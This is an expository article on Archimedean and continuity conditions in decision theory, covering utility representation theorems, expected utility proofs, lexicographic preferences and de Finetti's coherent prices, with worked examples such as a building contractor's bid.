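# Archimedean conditions in decision theory and the representation of preferences by expectations

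## Preferences, expectations and the Archimedean property

In decision theory, an Archimedean condition requires that no difference between two options be infinitely large or infinitely small compared with another. Suppose a person prefers x to y and y to z. Under an Archimedean condition, they would give up y for a gamble that yields either x or z if the chance of z is small enough, and would keep y if the chance of x is small enough. Such conditions are among the theory's standard axioms, and they help guarantee that a single scale of real numbers can represent all of a person's preferences. Whether they are demands of rationality or are there to make the mathematics work has long been disputed.

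### Preferences and utility functions

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a preference as a person's answers to a questionnaire. For each pair of options x and y, the person answers that they prefer x, prefer y, or find the two equally desirable. The usual symbols are x ≻ y for strict preference, x ∼ y for indifference, and x ≽ y ("x is at least as good as y") when either holds. A preference is complete if every pair gets one of the three answers. It is transitive if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. A parent who ranks one outing above another only when all the children agree has a transitive but incomplete preference, since the parent leaves a pair unranked when the children disagree.

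Neither property reliably describes how people behave. In Osborne and Rubinstein's survey, about 1,300 people made 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages, and only 15% of them never violated transitivity. Two of the packages were the same trip with its features listed in a different order, and that difference alone led many respondents to answer inconsistently. People who learn of such inconsistencies tend to be embarrassed and to change their answers, which is some reason to treat transitivity as a standard for preferences even where it doesn't describe them.

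A utility function u represents a preference ≽ if it gives each option a real number so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. If there are finitely many options and the preference is complete and transitive, such a function can be built by giving 1 to the worst options, 2 to the worst of those remaining, and so on. Osborne and Rubinstein apply this procedure to a cinema with 40 rows, counted from the screen, and 50 columns, counted from the left. One filmgoer always prefers a seat further back and, within a row, a seat further left, nearer the exit. The procedure gives 1 to the right-hand seat of the front row and 2,000 to the left-hand seat of the back row. The formula 50 × (row − 1) + (51 − column) yields the same numbers. Moving back one row adds 50, while moving within a row changes the number by at most 49, so a seat further back always gets a higher number.

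Such a result is a small representation theorem. Such theorems state that a preference satisfies certain axioms if, or exactly when, some numerical function of a certain form agrees with it. Fishburn remarks in the preface to *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) that some axioms are criteria of consistency and coherence, while others are structural or simplifying assumptions. It is not obvious which kind the Archimedean conditions are.

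### Lotteries, gambles and expectations

Most choices have uncertain results, which decision theory describes in two ways. In one, the probabilities are part of the description. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 30% chance of $100 and a 70% chance of $200. Given two lotteries p and q and a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1−α)q is the lottery that gives p with probability α and q otherwise. In Fishburn's example, p is the lottery just described and q gives $100 or $300 with equal chances. The mixture with a tenth of p and nine tenths of q gives $100 with probability 0.48, $200 with probability 0.07 and $300 with probability 0.45. Its expected payment is $197, which is a tenth of p's $170 plus nine tenths of q's $200.

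If u gives a utility to each outcome c, the expected utility of a lottery p is the sum of p(c)u(c) over all outcomes. Expected utility represents a preference when p ≽ q exactly if p has at least as high an expected utility as q. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, calls a function U on lotteries linear when U(αp + (1−α)q) = αU(p) + (1−α)U(q). Every expected utility is linear. With finitely many outcomes, every linear function on lotteries is also an expected utility, where u(c) is the value of U at the lottery that gives c for certain. So finding an expectation that represents a preference means finding a linear utility function, which requires much more than ordering the lotteries correctly.

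Independence is the axiom most responsible for linearity. It requires that if p ≻ q, then αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r for every lottery r and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1. The usual defence uses a coin toss. A person chooses p or q, and gets their choice on heads and r on tails. If they prefer p to q, the possibility of tails seems to give them no reason to change their mind. The best-known objection is an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance shared by both options, which yields $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain $500,000 to prefer the 11%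 chance of $500,000 as well. According to Fishburn, Allais took the pattern as evidence against the axiom, whereas the statistician Leonard Savage thought that many people would wish to revise their answers once they saw the conflict.

The other way to describe uncertainty starts from states of the world and leaves the probabilities open. A gamble is a bounded real-valued payoff, in units of utility, that depends on which state is the true one. For example, a bet that pays 3 if it rains tomorrow and loses 1 if it does not is a gamble, and it can be specified without knowing the chance of rain. A linear prevision is an expectation operator P that assigns each gamble f a real number P(f), never below the worst payoff of f, and satisfies P(f + g) = P(f) + P(g). The probability of an event is the value P assigns to the gamble that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If rain has probability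 0.3, the bet on rain has expectation 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2. These probabilities are finitely additive: the probabilities of finitely many mutually exclusive events sum to the probability that one of them happens, but this need not hold for infinitely many. A linear prevision represents a preference among gambles when f ≽ g exactly if P(f) ≥ P(g).

### The Archimedean property, in numbers and in preferences

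The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that for any positive real numbers a and b, some whole number n makes na greater than b. Equivalently, no positive real number is smaller than all of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If no multiple of a exceeded b, the multiples of a would have a least upper bound s. Since s − a is less than s, it would not be an upper bound, so some multiple na would exceed it. Then (n+1)a would exceed s, which is impossible because s is an upper bound.

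Any preference that an expected utility represents inherits the property. Let p ≻ q ≻ r, and give these lotteries the expected utilities 1,000, 1 and 0. A mixture with chance α of p and otherwise r is worth 1,000α, so it is worse than q as soon as α falls below one in a thousand. In general, q exceeds r by some positive amount a, and p exceeds r by some larger amount b. Some whole number n makes na greater than b, and a chance 1/n of p, with r otherwise, is then worse than q. The same reasoning, with a small chance of r in place of the small chance of p, yields a mixture better than q. This gives the Archimedean axiom:

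If p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1−α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1−β)r.

Under the axiom, if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse. The derivation above shows that any preference represented by a real-valued expectation satisfies the axiom. By the expected utility theorem, any preference that satisfies the axiom together with completeness, transitivity and independence has such a representation.

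A person can violate the axiom in either direction. Fishburn has someone choose between $1 for certain and an offer that depends on n flips of a coin: execution if every flip lands heads, and $2 otherwise. Anyone who ranks $2 above $1 and $1 above execution, and who takes the certain dollar however large n is, violates the axiom. With 100 flips, the fatal sequence is one among 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰, and Fishburn expects many people to find some number of flips at which they would accept the offer. The filmgoer could violate the axiom in the other direction. Suppose they hold a ticket for the left-hand seat of the front row, and someone offers to exchange it for the right-hand seat of the same row plus a small chance of an upgrade to the right-hand seat at the back. If the seat numbers above (50, 1 and 1,951) are also utilities whose expectation guides the choice, the filmgoer refuses whenever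 the chance is below about 2.5%. If they care so much about rows that they accept however small the chance is, no expected utility represents their preference. Both versions of the filmgoer rank the 2,000 seats identically, so the infinite difference in importance appears only in how they rank lotteries.

A second condition, mixture continuity, does similar work. For all lotteries p, q and r, the two sets

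{α ∈ [0,1] : αp + (1−α)q ≽ r} and {α ∈ [0,1] : r ≽ αp + (1−α)q}

are closed, which means that each contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. In words: a weak preference that holds for mixtures arbitrarily close to a lottery also holds for that lottery. Someone who cares only whether their chance of a prize reaches one half violates the condition. For them, no chance at all is as good as a chance of 0.49, or 0.499, or any other number below one half, but it is not as good as one half. They satisfy the Archimedean axiom nonetheless, and trivially, since they distinguish only two grades of lottery and the axiom applies only where there are three. They do violate independence: they prefer an even chance to none, but lose that preference when each is mixed half and half with no chance.

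Denti uses the name "continuity" for mixture continuity, while other textbooks use it for the Archimedean axiom. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, complain that there is no single, unambiguous version of the postulate, and they sort out which versions imply which. For a complete preference, mixture continuity implies the Archimedean axiom. Let p ≻ q ≻ r. The values of α for which q is at least as good as αp + (1−α)r form a closed set that excludes α = 1, so the set also excludes every α close enough to 1. For those α, completeness implies that the mixture is strictly better than q. A matching argument near α = 0 gives a mixture that is strictly worse. If the preference is also transitive and satisfies independence, the converse holds, so a theorem can assume either condition. Uyanik and Khan show that without completeness, mixture continuity does not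 guarantee the Archimedean property.

### An order that no real-valued function represents

The standard example of a preference that breaks both conditions is the lexicographic order, which ranks lists of numbers as a dictionary ranks words. For pairs of real numbers, (x₁, x₂) ≻ (y₁, y₂) if x₁ > y₁, or if x₁ = y₁ and x₂ > y₂. The order is complete and transitive. If mixing two pairs means averaging them coordinate by coordinate, the order also satisfies independence, because mixing two pairs with the same third pair shrinks the differences between them without reversing any.

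The lexicographic order fails the Archimedean axiom, as the pairs (1, 0) ≻ (0, 1) ≻ (0, 0) show. A mixture of the best and the worst of these has the form (β, 0), and it is better than (0, 1) for every β above 0. Mixture continuity also fails, even for triples that satisfy the Archimedean axiom's condition. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, take the pairs (1/2, 1) ≻ (1/3, 0) ≻ (0, 1). Mixtures of the outer two have the form (t/2, 1). They are worse than (1/3, 0) when t is below 2/3 and better when t is 2/3 or more, so no mixture is indifferent to (1/3, 0).

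No real-valued utility function represents this order on the whole plane. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, traces this result to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1954. Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*.

1. Suppose that a function u represents the order. For each real number a, the pair (a, 2) is better than (a, 1), so u(a, 2) > u(a, 1). Each a therefore has its own interval of utilities, from u(a, 1) up to u(a, 2).
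2. If b > a, then (b, 1) is better than (a, 2), so u(b, 1) > u(a, 2). The interval for b lies wholly above the interval for a, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Between any two real numbers there is a rational number, that is, a fraction of whole numbers. Choose one inside each interval. Different values of a then receive different rational numbers.
4. The rational numbers are countable: one can arrange them in a sequence that reaches each of them eventually. No sequence reaches all the real numbers. There are therefore too few rationals to give every real number a its own, and u cannot exist.

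The proof assumes only that u puts the pairs in the right order; u need not be linear or even continuous. A utility function can also fail to exist in one dimension. Fishburn orders the numbers from −1 to 1 by absolute value and breaks ties in favour of the positive number. Each positive x then ranks immediately above −x, so a utility function would need a separate gap for each of uncountably many such pairs. Fishburn also proves that a complete and transitive preference has a real-valued utility function exactly when some countable collection of its indifference classes (sets of equally good options) has a member between any two classes outside the collection. Fishburn admits that this condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation.

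A preference can violate the Archimedean axiom and still have a utility function. One example is the lexicographic order on pairs of rational numbers, mixed only in rational proportions. The set of pairs is countable, and every complete and transitive preference on a countable set has a utility function. But (β, 0) beats (0, 1) for every positive rational β, so the axiom fails and no linear function represents the order. Conversely, Fishburn notes that completeness, transitivity and the Archimedean axiom do not by themselves guarantee a utility function on lotteries, although they do when combined with independence.

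Nine cases follow. Five keep an Archimedean condition but change other parts of the theory. For lotteries with known probabilities, a single expected utility represents the preferences. For bets on uncertain events, the probabilities must also be derived from the person's preferences. Incomplete preferences require a set of expected utilities. The theory of desirable gambles starts from the set of bets a person would accept. Choice functions describe choices among several options that cannot be reduced to comparisons of pairs. The other four cases drop the condition. Lexicographic utilities allow one good to matter infinitely more than another. An outcome such as death may be so bad that no gain can offset it at any probability. Lexicographic probabilities allow an event to be infinitely unlikely but still possible. With infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real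 number, a single expectation still represents the preferences, but its values are no longer restricted to the real numbers.

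## Lotteries with known probabilities: one expected utility

When the probabilities are given, the order axioms, independence and the Archimedean axiom are together exactly what a single expected utility requires. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved this in 1947:

A preference among lotteries is complete and transitive and satisfies independence and the Archimedean axiom if and only if some expected utility represents it.

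Independence was only implicit in von Neumann and Morgenstern's version. Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, credits the first explicit statements to Jacob Marschak and John Nash in 1950 and Edmond Malinvaud in 1952.

### The proof for finitely many outcomes

The proof compares every lottery with mixtures of a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. It uses independence for indifference as well as strict preference: if p ∼ q, then αp + (1−α)r ∼ αq + (1−α)r. If b ∼ w, all lotteries are equally good and a constant utility represents the preference, so suppose b ≻ w. Write m(α) for the mixture αb + (1−α)w.

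1. Every lottery p lies between b and w. Replace the outcomes of p by b, one at a time. By independence no replacement makes the lottery worse, and the last one turns it into b for certain, so b ≽ p. Replacing the outcomes by w shows in the same way that p ≽ w.
2. A higher chance of b is better. Let α > β. Independence gives m(α) ≻ w. Now m(β) is itself a mixture, with weight β/α on m(α) and the rest on w. Replacing the w in it by the better m(α) yields m(α), so m(α) ≻ m(β).
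3. Exactly one mixture m(α) is as good as p. If p ∼ b or p ∼ w, take α = 1 or α = 0. Otherwise b ≻ p ≻ w. Suppose that no mixture is as good as p. By step 2, there is then a number s such that m(α) is worse than p for every α < s and better for every α > s. The mixture m(s) must itself be worse or better. If it is worse, then b ≻ p ≻ m(s), and by the Archimedean axiom some mixture of b and m(s) is worse than p. But that mixture is m(α) for some α > s, and all of those are better. If m(s) is better, then m(s) ≻ p ≻ w, and some mixture of m(s) and w is better than p. That mixture is m(α) for some α < s, and all of those are worse. Either way there is a contradiction, so some m(α) is as good as p. By step 2 there is only one such α. Call it U(p).
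4. U is linear. Since p ∼ m(U(p)) and q ∼ m(U(q)), applying independence twice shows that λp + (1−λ)q is as good as λm(U(p)) + (1−λ)m(U(q)). The latter is a mixture of b and w in which b has probability λU(p) + (1−λ)U(q), so this number is U(λp + (1−λ)q).
5. U represents the preference. By step 2, p ≽ q exactly when U(p) ≥ U(q). Since U is linear and there are finitely many outcomes, it is an expected utility.

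Denti proves steps 2 and 4 in this way, and the argument in step 3 is Fishburn's. Only step 3 uses the Archimedean axiom. Order and independence guarantee a threshold s, with mixtures worse than p below it and better than p above it, but they allow the comparison to jump from worse to better at s. The axiom rules out this jump, so the mixture at s is exactly as good as p.

It also removes the need to assume independence for indifference separately, by an argument that Fishburn credits to a 1967 paper by Jensen. Suppose p ∼ q and both are better than r, but p′ = αp + (1−α)r is worse than q′ = αq + (1−α)r. Then p′ lies strictly between r and q′, so by the reasoning of step 3, some mixture of q′ and r is exactly as good as p′. This mixture equals αq″ + (1−α)r, where q″ is a mixture of q and r. Since q″ is worse than q, it is also worse than p, so by strict independence this mixture is worse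 than p′, a contradiction. Similar arguments cover the cases in which r is not worse than p.

### A contractor's utilities

Fishburn illustrates the method with a building contractor preparing a sealed bid for a job that will cost $200,000 to complete. Work is scarce, and the contractor would take the job at a loss of up to $10,000. The contractor is indifferent between a certain profit of $50,000 and a gamble with an 80% chance of a $100,000 profit and a 20% chance of a $10,000 loss. If the $100,000 profit has utility 1 and the $10,000 loss has utility 0, the $50,000 profit has utility 0.8.

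Let lottery p give a 10% chance of the $100,000 profit, an 80% chance of the $50,000 profit and a 10% chance of the loss. Let q give a 70% chance of the $100,000 profit and a 30% chance of the loss. Replacing the $50,000 profit in p with the equally good gamble turns p into a 74% chance (10% + 80% × 80%) of the $100,000 profit, with the loss otherwise. Since 74% is more than 70%, the contractor prefers p, although p's expected profit is $49,000 and q's is $67,000. Fishburn combines utilities of this kind with the contractor's estimated chance of winning the job at each price, and finds that a bid of about $206,000 has the highest expected utility.

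A small change to the contractor's preference produces the jump. Suppose they rank lotteries by the same expected utilities but break ties in favour of the larger chance of $100,000. They now prefer the certain $50,000 to any gamble between the two extremes with less than an 80% chance of $100,000, and prefer any such gamble with a chance of 80% or more to the certain $50,000, so no gamble is exactly as good. This preference is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, but it violates the Archimedean axiom. The 80% gamble is better than the certain $50,000, which is better than the 79% gamble, yet every mixture of the two gambles gives a chance below 80% and is therefore worse than the certain $50,000.

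The values 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes are arbitrary, but fixing them determines U. If v is another linear function that represents the preference, then v(p) = v(m(U(p))) = U(p)v(b) + (1−U(p))v(w), so v is U multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Ratios of utility differences are therefore the same on every scale. For the original contractor, the step from the loss to the $50,000 profit is always four times the step from there to the $100,000 profit. Cubing all the expected utilities would preserve the ranking of lotteries, but the result would not be linear and so would not be an expected utility.

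The previous section covered the other half of the theorem, that an expected utility implies the axiom. The utilities also determine where the ranking between y and a mixture of x and z changes. If x ≻ y ≻ z, the mixture is as good as y when the chance of x is t = (U(y) − U(z)) / (U(x) − U(z)), which lies strictly between 0 and 1. For the contractor, t is 0.8.

### The probability triangle, with and without the axiom

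The mixtures of three lotteries x ≻ y ≻ z form a triangle when the horizontal axis is the probability of z and the vertical axis is the probability of x. The corner where both probabilities are zero is y, the right-hand end of the base is z, and the top is x. Lotteries get better upwards and to the left. Under an expected utility, equally good lotteries lie on parallel straight lines with slope t/(1−t). The contractor's lines have slope 4, so if the chance of the loss rises by one percentage point, the chance of the $100,000 profit must rise by four points to balance it, and the chance of $50,000 falls by five.

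Now keep the order axioms and independence, but suppose that no mixture of x and z is worse than y, however small the chance of x. Every such mixture is then better than y, because halving its chance of x makes it worse and still leaves it at least as good as y. This is enough to determine how all mixtures of the three compare. Let p and q be two of them, and suppose p gives x the higher probability. By independence, it suffices to compare what remains of p and q after removing the part they share. The remainder of p contains x, and the remainder of q contains only y, z or both. There are two possibilities:

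- The remainder of p contains both x and z, and the remainder of q is y alone. The remainder of p is better, because every mixture of x and z is better than y.
- Everything in the remainder of p is better than everything in the remainder of q, so p is better by independence.

If p and q give x the same probability, the one with more probability on y and less on z is better. The preference is therefore lexicographic, since it ranks lotteries first by the probability of x and uses the probability of y only to break ties.

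The parallel lines in the triangle are now horizontal, as they would be if t fell to zero. They are no longer lines of indifference, because lotteries improve to the left along each line, and no two different lotteries in the triangle are equally good. If instead no mixture of x and z is better than y, the lines are vertical. Lotteries are then ranked first by the probability of z, with ties broken by the probability of x. Someone who keeps the certain dollar in Fishburn's example, however many coin flips would have to go against them before they were executed, has a preference of this kind.

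By the rational-number argument of the previous section, no real-valued function, linear or not, represents either order. That argument fails for the lexicographic order on pairs of rational numbers only because there are countably many such pairs. When all real probabilities are available and independence holds, preferences that violate the Archimedean axiom have no utility function at all. Ozbek illustrates this with preferences that rank lotteries by one expected utility and break ties by another. The tie-breaking contractor has preferences of this kind. Their lines still have slope 4, but lotteries get better as one moves up each line. With more than three outcomes, a preference can be lexicographic on some triangles and have ordinary indifference lines on others. Hausner's theorem, covered in the section on lexicographic utility, describes the general form.

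Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories*, prove the theorem geometrically for any number of outcomes. An arrow from one lottery to another is improving if the second lottery is preferred to the first. Independence implies that sums and positive multiples of improving arrows point in improving directions. The Archimedean axiom implies that an improving direction, tilted any way, still improves if the tilt is small enough. A separation theorem from convex geometry then yields a linear function that increases in every improving direction, and that function is the utility. In the triangle with horizontal lines, the arrow from z to y is improving, but even the slightest downward tilt makes it worsening. A linear function that never contradicts the preference must therefore give y and z the same value, even though y is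 better.

### Four versions of the continuity axiom

Several conditions can take the place of the Archimedean axiom in the theorem.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Archimedean axiom | If p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse. |
| Solvability | If p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. |
| Mixture continuity | For all p, q and r, the values of α at which αp + (1−α)q is at least as good as r form a closed set, and so do the values at which r is at least as good as the mixture. |
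| Topological continuity | For every p, the lotteries better than p form an open set, and so do the lotteries worse than p. |

Uyanik and Khan class the Archimedean axiom and mixture continuity as scalar conditions, which refer only to numbers between 0 and 1 and make sense wherever options can be mixed. Topological continuity also requires a definition of when two lotteries are close. This is simple with finitely many outcomes: two lotteries are close when they give every outcome nearly the same probability.

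For a complete and transitive preference, topological continuity implies mixture continuity, which implies both solvability and the Archimedean axiom. Without independence, these implications do not all reverse. For example, someone might care only whether a prize is certain, possible but uncertain, or impossible. If one lottery ranks strictly between two others, it makes the prize possible but uncertain. Every mixture of the other two does the same, so the person is indifferent between that mixture and the middle lottery. Solvability therefore holds, but the Archimedean axiom fails because no mixture is strictly better than the middle lottery.

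With independence and finitely many outcomes, all four conditions are equivalent. Each is enough for step 3 of the proof. Solvability gives the conclusion of that step directly. Under mixture continuity, Denti argues, the values of α at which m(α) is at least as good as p form a closed set, and so do those at which it is at most as good. Together the two sets cover the interval from 0 to 1. Two non-empty closed sets cannot cover an interval without overlapping, and where they overlap, m(α) ∼ p. So any one of the four conditions leads to an expected utility, and an expected utility satisfies all four, because small changes in probabilities change it only slightly.

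Much of this agreement remains when independence is weakened to convexity, which requires that the lotteries at least as good as any given one form a convex set. For finitely many outcomes, Ghosh and colleagues cite a theorem by Uyanik and Khan that topological continuity, mixture continuity and an Archimedean condition are equivalent under convexity. This Archimedean condition is stronger than the usual one because it requires that if p ≻ q, then p remains better after a small enough amount of any third lottery is mixed into either p or q. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński derive the stronger condition from the usual axiom and independence, so the difference matters only when independence is absent.

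With infinitely many outcomes, topological continuity is no longer equivalent to the other conditions. Suppose someone maximises expected money and is offered a lottery with a 1/n chance of $n and otherwise $0. For every n, they find this exactly as good as $1 for certain. But as n grows, the lottery converges weakly (the usual sense of convergence for probability distributions) to $0 for certain, which they find worse than $1. Their preference is therefore not topologically continuous, although it satisfies the Archimedean axiom. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński show that topological continuity and independence together yield a continuous and bounded utility function, which excludes this preference because its utility function is unbounded.

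However, the stronger condition, topological continuity, guarantees that a linear utility function is an expectation even for lotteries that spread their probability over infinitely many outcomes. Linearity alone does not guarantee this, because it concerns mixtures of finitely many lotteries. Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper (2011), in *A von Neumann–Morgenstern Representation Result without Weak Continuity Assumption*, consider topological continuity a substantial demand and do without it for lotteries over an interval of real numbers. They show that a preference over such lotteries already has an expected utility if it has a linear utility function and respects stochastic dominance (shifting probability towards higher numbers never makes a lottery worse).

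### The Herstein–Milnor theorem

Israel Herstein and John Milnor published the best-known version with mixture continuity in 1953. Denti explains that they wanted a theorem that placed no topology on the set of lotteries. Their options form a mixture set, which is any set with an operation that assigns an option αp + (1−α)q to each pair p, q and each α from 0 to 1, subject to three rules:

- 1p + 0q = p.
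- αp + (1−α)q = (1−α)q + αp.
- α[βp + (1−β)q] + (1−α)q = αβp + (1−αβ)q.

The third rule reduces a two-stage mixture to a single stage. Lotteries satisfy the rules, and so do lists of numbers averaged entry by entry.

The theorem states that a preference on a mixture set has a linear utility function exactly when it is complete, transitive and mixture continuous and satisfies a reduced form of independence that covers only indifference and equal mixtures: if p ∼ q, then ½p + ½r ∼ ½q + ½r. The theorem does not require a best and a worst option. Under the usual form of independence, Fishburn and Denti handle the general case by fixing two options r and s with s ≻ r. They apply the argument for a best and a worst option to each range of options that contains both r and s, and scale each result so that r gets 0 and s gets 1. Where two ranges overlap, their scales agree, because the values at r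 and s determine the whole linear scale.

Ozbek describes a trade-off between the two classical theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern use the weaker continuity condition and the stronger independence axiom, while Herstein and Milnor do the reverse. The two weaker conditions together do not guarantee an expected utility. Suppose someone cares only whether a prize is certain, and is indifferent among all smaller chances, including zero. Like the person in the previous section who cared only about reaching an even chance, they satisfy the Archimedean axiom but violate mixture continuity. They also satisfy Herstein and Milnor's independence axiom. If two different chances of the prize are equally good to them, both are below 1, and mixing each half and half with any third chance leaves both below 1. Yet no expected utility represents their preference, because a linear function that is constant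 for all chances below 1 has the same value at 1.

### Indifferent lotteries in place of continuity

Lexicographic preferences never rank two different lotteries in the triangle as equally good, so one might also exclude them by assuming that some pair of different lotteries there is equally good.

Ozbek takes a step in this direction with a weak continuity axiom. It requires that, for any two outcomes other than the worst, there are two equally good lotteries, one with a higher chance of the first outcome and the other with a higher chance of the second, that otherwise differ only in their chance of the worst outcome. Ozbek shows that if preferences have a unique best and a unique worst outcome, this axiom guarantees an expected utility even when independence is replaced by two weaker requirements. The first is that mixing two lotteries with the worst outcome in the same proportion never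 changes their ranking. The second is that a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them, or is as good as both if they are equally good.

Bauch (2025), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, keeps full independence and adds an axiom called Indifferent Points. With n + 1 outcomes, the lotteries form an n-dimensional figure. The axiom requires only one set of n equally good lotteries that span a hyperplane, a flat set with n − 1 dimensions. With three outcomes, the figure is a triangle and the hyperplane is a line, so any two different lotteries that are equally good are enough. With four outcomes, the figure is a tetrahedron and the hyperplane is a plane, so the axiom requires three equally good lotteries that do not lie on one line. Bauch proves that a complete and transitive preference with independence has an expected utility exactly when it satisfies Indifferent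 Points.

Suppose that two different lotteries over three outcomes, p and p′, are equally good. By independence, every lottery on the line through them is as good as they are. Now suppose that shifting both by the same amount d gives two more lotteries, p + d and p′ + d. Mixing p and p′ half and half with p + d gives two equally good lotteries, ½p + ½(p + d) and ½p′ + ½(p + d). The second is the same lottery as ½p + ½(p′ + d). So p + d and p′ + d are equally good when mixed half and half with p, and by independence they are equally good on their own. Parallel lines of indifference therefore cover the triangle. If one line is better than another, independence also makes the lotteries improve steadily from line to line in that direction. The position of a lottery's line is then its utility. For the contractor, the judgement that $50,000 is as good as the 80% gamble fixes the slope at 4, which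 determines every comparison among lotteries over the three outcomes.

One indifference is not enough when there are more outcomes. Suppose someone ranks lotteries over four outcomes by the probability of the best one, and breaks ties by an expected utility over the other three. This person is indifferent between many lotteries, but each set of equally good lotteries lies on a line, and the axiom requires a plane.

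In form, this removes the need for a continuity axiom. Indifferent Points mentions no limits and no open or closed sets, and it requires only that some finite set of lotteries exist, whereas the Archimedean axiom imposes a condition on every ranked triple. Without independence, it differs from the usual conditions. Bauch describes a preference that treats all lotteries with exactly a 50% chance of a particular outcome as equally good and ranks everything else lexicographically. This preference satisfies Indifferent Points and violates all four conditions in the table. A later version, *Expected Utility Without Assuming Continuity* (Bauch, 2026), finds that the axiom is weaker than solvability and neither implies nor is implied by the Archimedean axiom.

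Given independence, however, the two axioms exclude exactly the same preferences, since each is then equivalent to having an expected utility. Someone who is indifferent between $50,000 and an 80% gamble trades risk of the loss for a chance of the large profit at a finite rate, which a lexicographic preference rules out. Someone who doubts that all their values trade off at finite rates therefore has the same reason to doubt that they are indifferent between enough lotteries. Bauch's theorem assumes only a few instances of such trade-offs, but given independence, those instances imply the full Archimedean axiom.

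Whether a person's choices can reveal a violation of continuity depends on the form of independence assumed. In *The Empirical Content of Expected Utility*, Mononen proves that continuity adds no empirical content to completeness, transitivity and a strong independence axiom, but adds some when independence takes one of its common weaker forms. The tie-breaking contractor illustrates the first result. Any finite list of their choices also fits an expected utility that assigns $50,000 a value very slightly below 0.8, so no finite questionnaire could reveal that they violate continuity. The person who cares only about certainty illustrates the second result. They are indifferent between no chance of the prize and a 90% chance, and they prefer the certain prize to none. No expected utility fits both answers, although neither answer conflicts with the order axioms or with Herstein and Milnor's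 form of independence.

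## Bets on uncertain events: de Finetti's prices and Savage's small events

When a payoff depends on the weather or a horse race, its probabilities are unknown, and the theory must derive them from the person's preferences. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, started from the prices at which a person would trade gambles. Leonard Savage started from which of two events a person would rather bet on. Both theories need an Archimedean condition to arrive at real numbers, and both include that condition in an axiom that also serves other purposes.

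### Fair prices and sure losses

De Finetti's gambles pay in units of utility, so his theory assumes a utility scale and derives only the probabilities. A person's price for a gamble f is the number P(f) such that they are indifferent between f and receiving P(f) for certain. They must be willing to buy or sell f at that price, in any quantity. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, divide the set-up into three requirements: every gamble is bounded, the person can compare any two gambles, and every gamble has a real number as its price.

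De Finetti also requires the prices to be coherent, meaning that no finite set of trades the person accepts may lose them, in total, at least some fixed positive amount in every state. Suppose someone sets a price of 0.4 on a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.7 on a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. They are then willing to buy both for 1.1, but exactly one ticket will pay, so they lose 0.1 whatever the weather. With prices of 0.3 and 0.6, they would sell both tickets for 0.9 and pay out 1, again losing 0.1. Only prices that sum to 1 avoid a sure loss in both directions.

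De Finetti's theorem generalises the example to any collection of bounded gambles that includes every constant payoff and every sum and multiple of its members.

Prices for these gambles are coherent if and only if they are the expectations of the gambles under one finitely additive probability.

One half of the proof constructs the losing trades. If P(f + g) is less than P(f) + P(g) by d, the person will buy f and g separately and sell f + g. The payoffs cancel in every state, so the person loses d. If P(f + g) is larger, the opposite trades lose the difference. If P(f) is below the worst payoff of f, selling f loses at least the gap in every state. Coherent prices are therefore additive and never below the worst payoff, so they form a linear prevision. The other half starts from prices that are expectations. Each trade at the stated price then has expectation zero, and so does any finite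 sum of trades. A sum that lost at least ε in every state would have expectation at most −ε, so no such sum exists.

A person who has priced only a few gambles can always extend their prices coherently to any other bounded gamble, usually in more than one way. If the rain ticket costs 0.3, a ticket on heavy rain can have any price from 0 to 0.3. Someone who declines to choose a single price in that range needs a set of linear previsions, which the section on desirable gambles introduces.

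Coherence excludes only losses that are bounded away from zero. Suppose the state is a positive whole number and a person gives each number probability zero, perhaps because they consider all of them equally likely. A gamble that loses 1/n in state n then has a price of zero. It loses more than 1/1,000 in only finitely many states, which together have probability zero, so its expectation is at least −1/1,000, and the same argument works for any smaller positive number in place of 1/1,000. The person will accept the gamble for nothing, although it loses in every state. Their prices are coherent, but their probability is not countably additive, since it gives zero to each number and 1 to all of them together.

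Seidenfeld and Schervish, in *A Conflict between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book*, point out that de Finetti and Savage both refused to require countable additivity. Savage (1972) holds that an assumption belongs among the postulates only if violating it seems inconsistent or unreasonable, and notes that many people find a uniform distribution over the whole numbers natural. Coherence allows a person to give away a ticket that might pay. The section on lexicographic probabilities takes up this conflict with weak dominance.

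### The Archimedean condition in the price

Requiring every gamble to have a real-valued price rules out some ways of breaking ties between gambles with equal expectations. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.3 and, like the tie-breaking contractor, ranks gambles by expectation and then applies a tie-breaking rule, which favours the gamble that pays more if it rains. The rain ticket then has no price, because this person prefers the ticket to a sure 0.3 but prefers any larger sure amount to the ticket.

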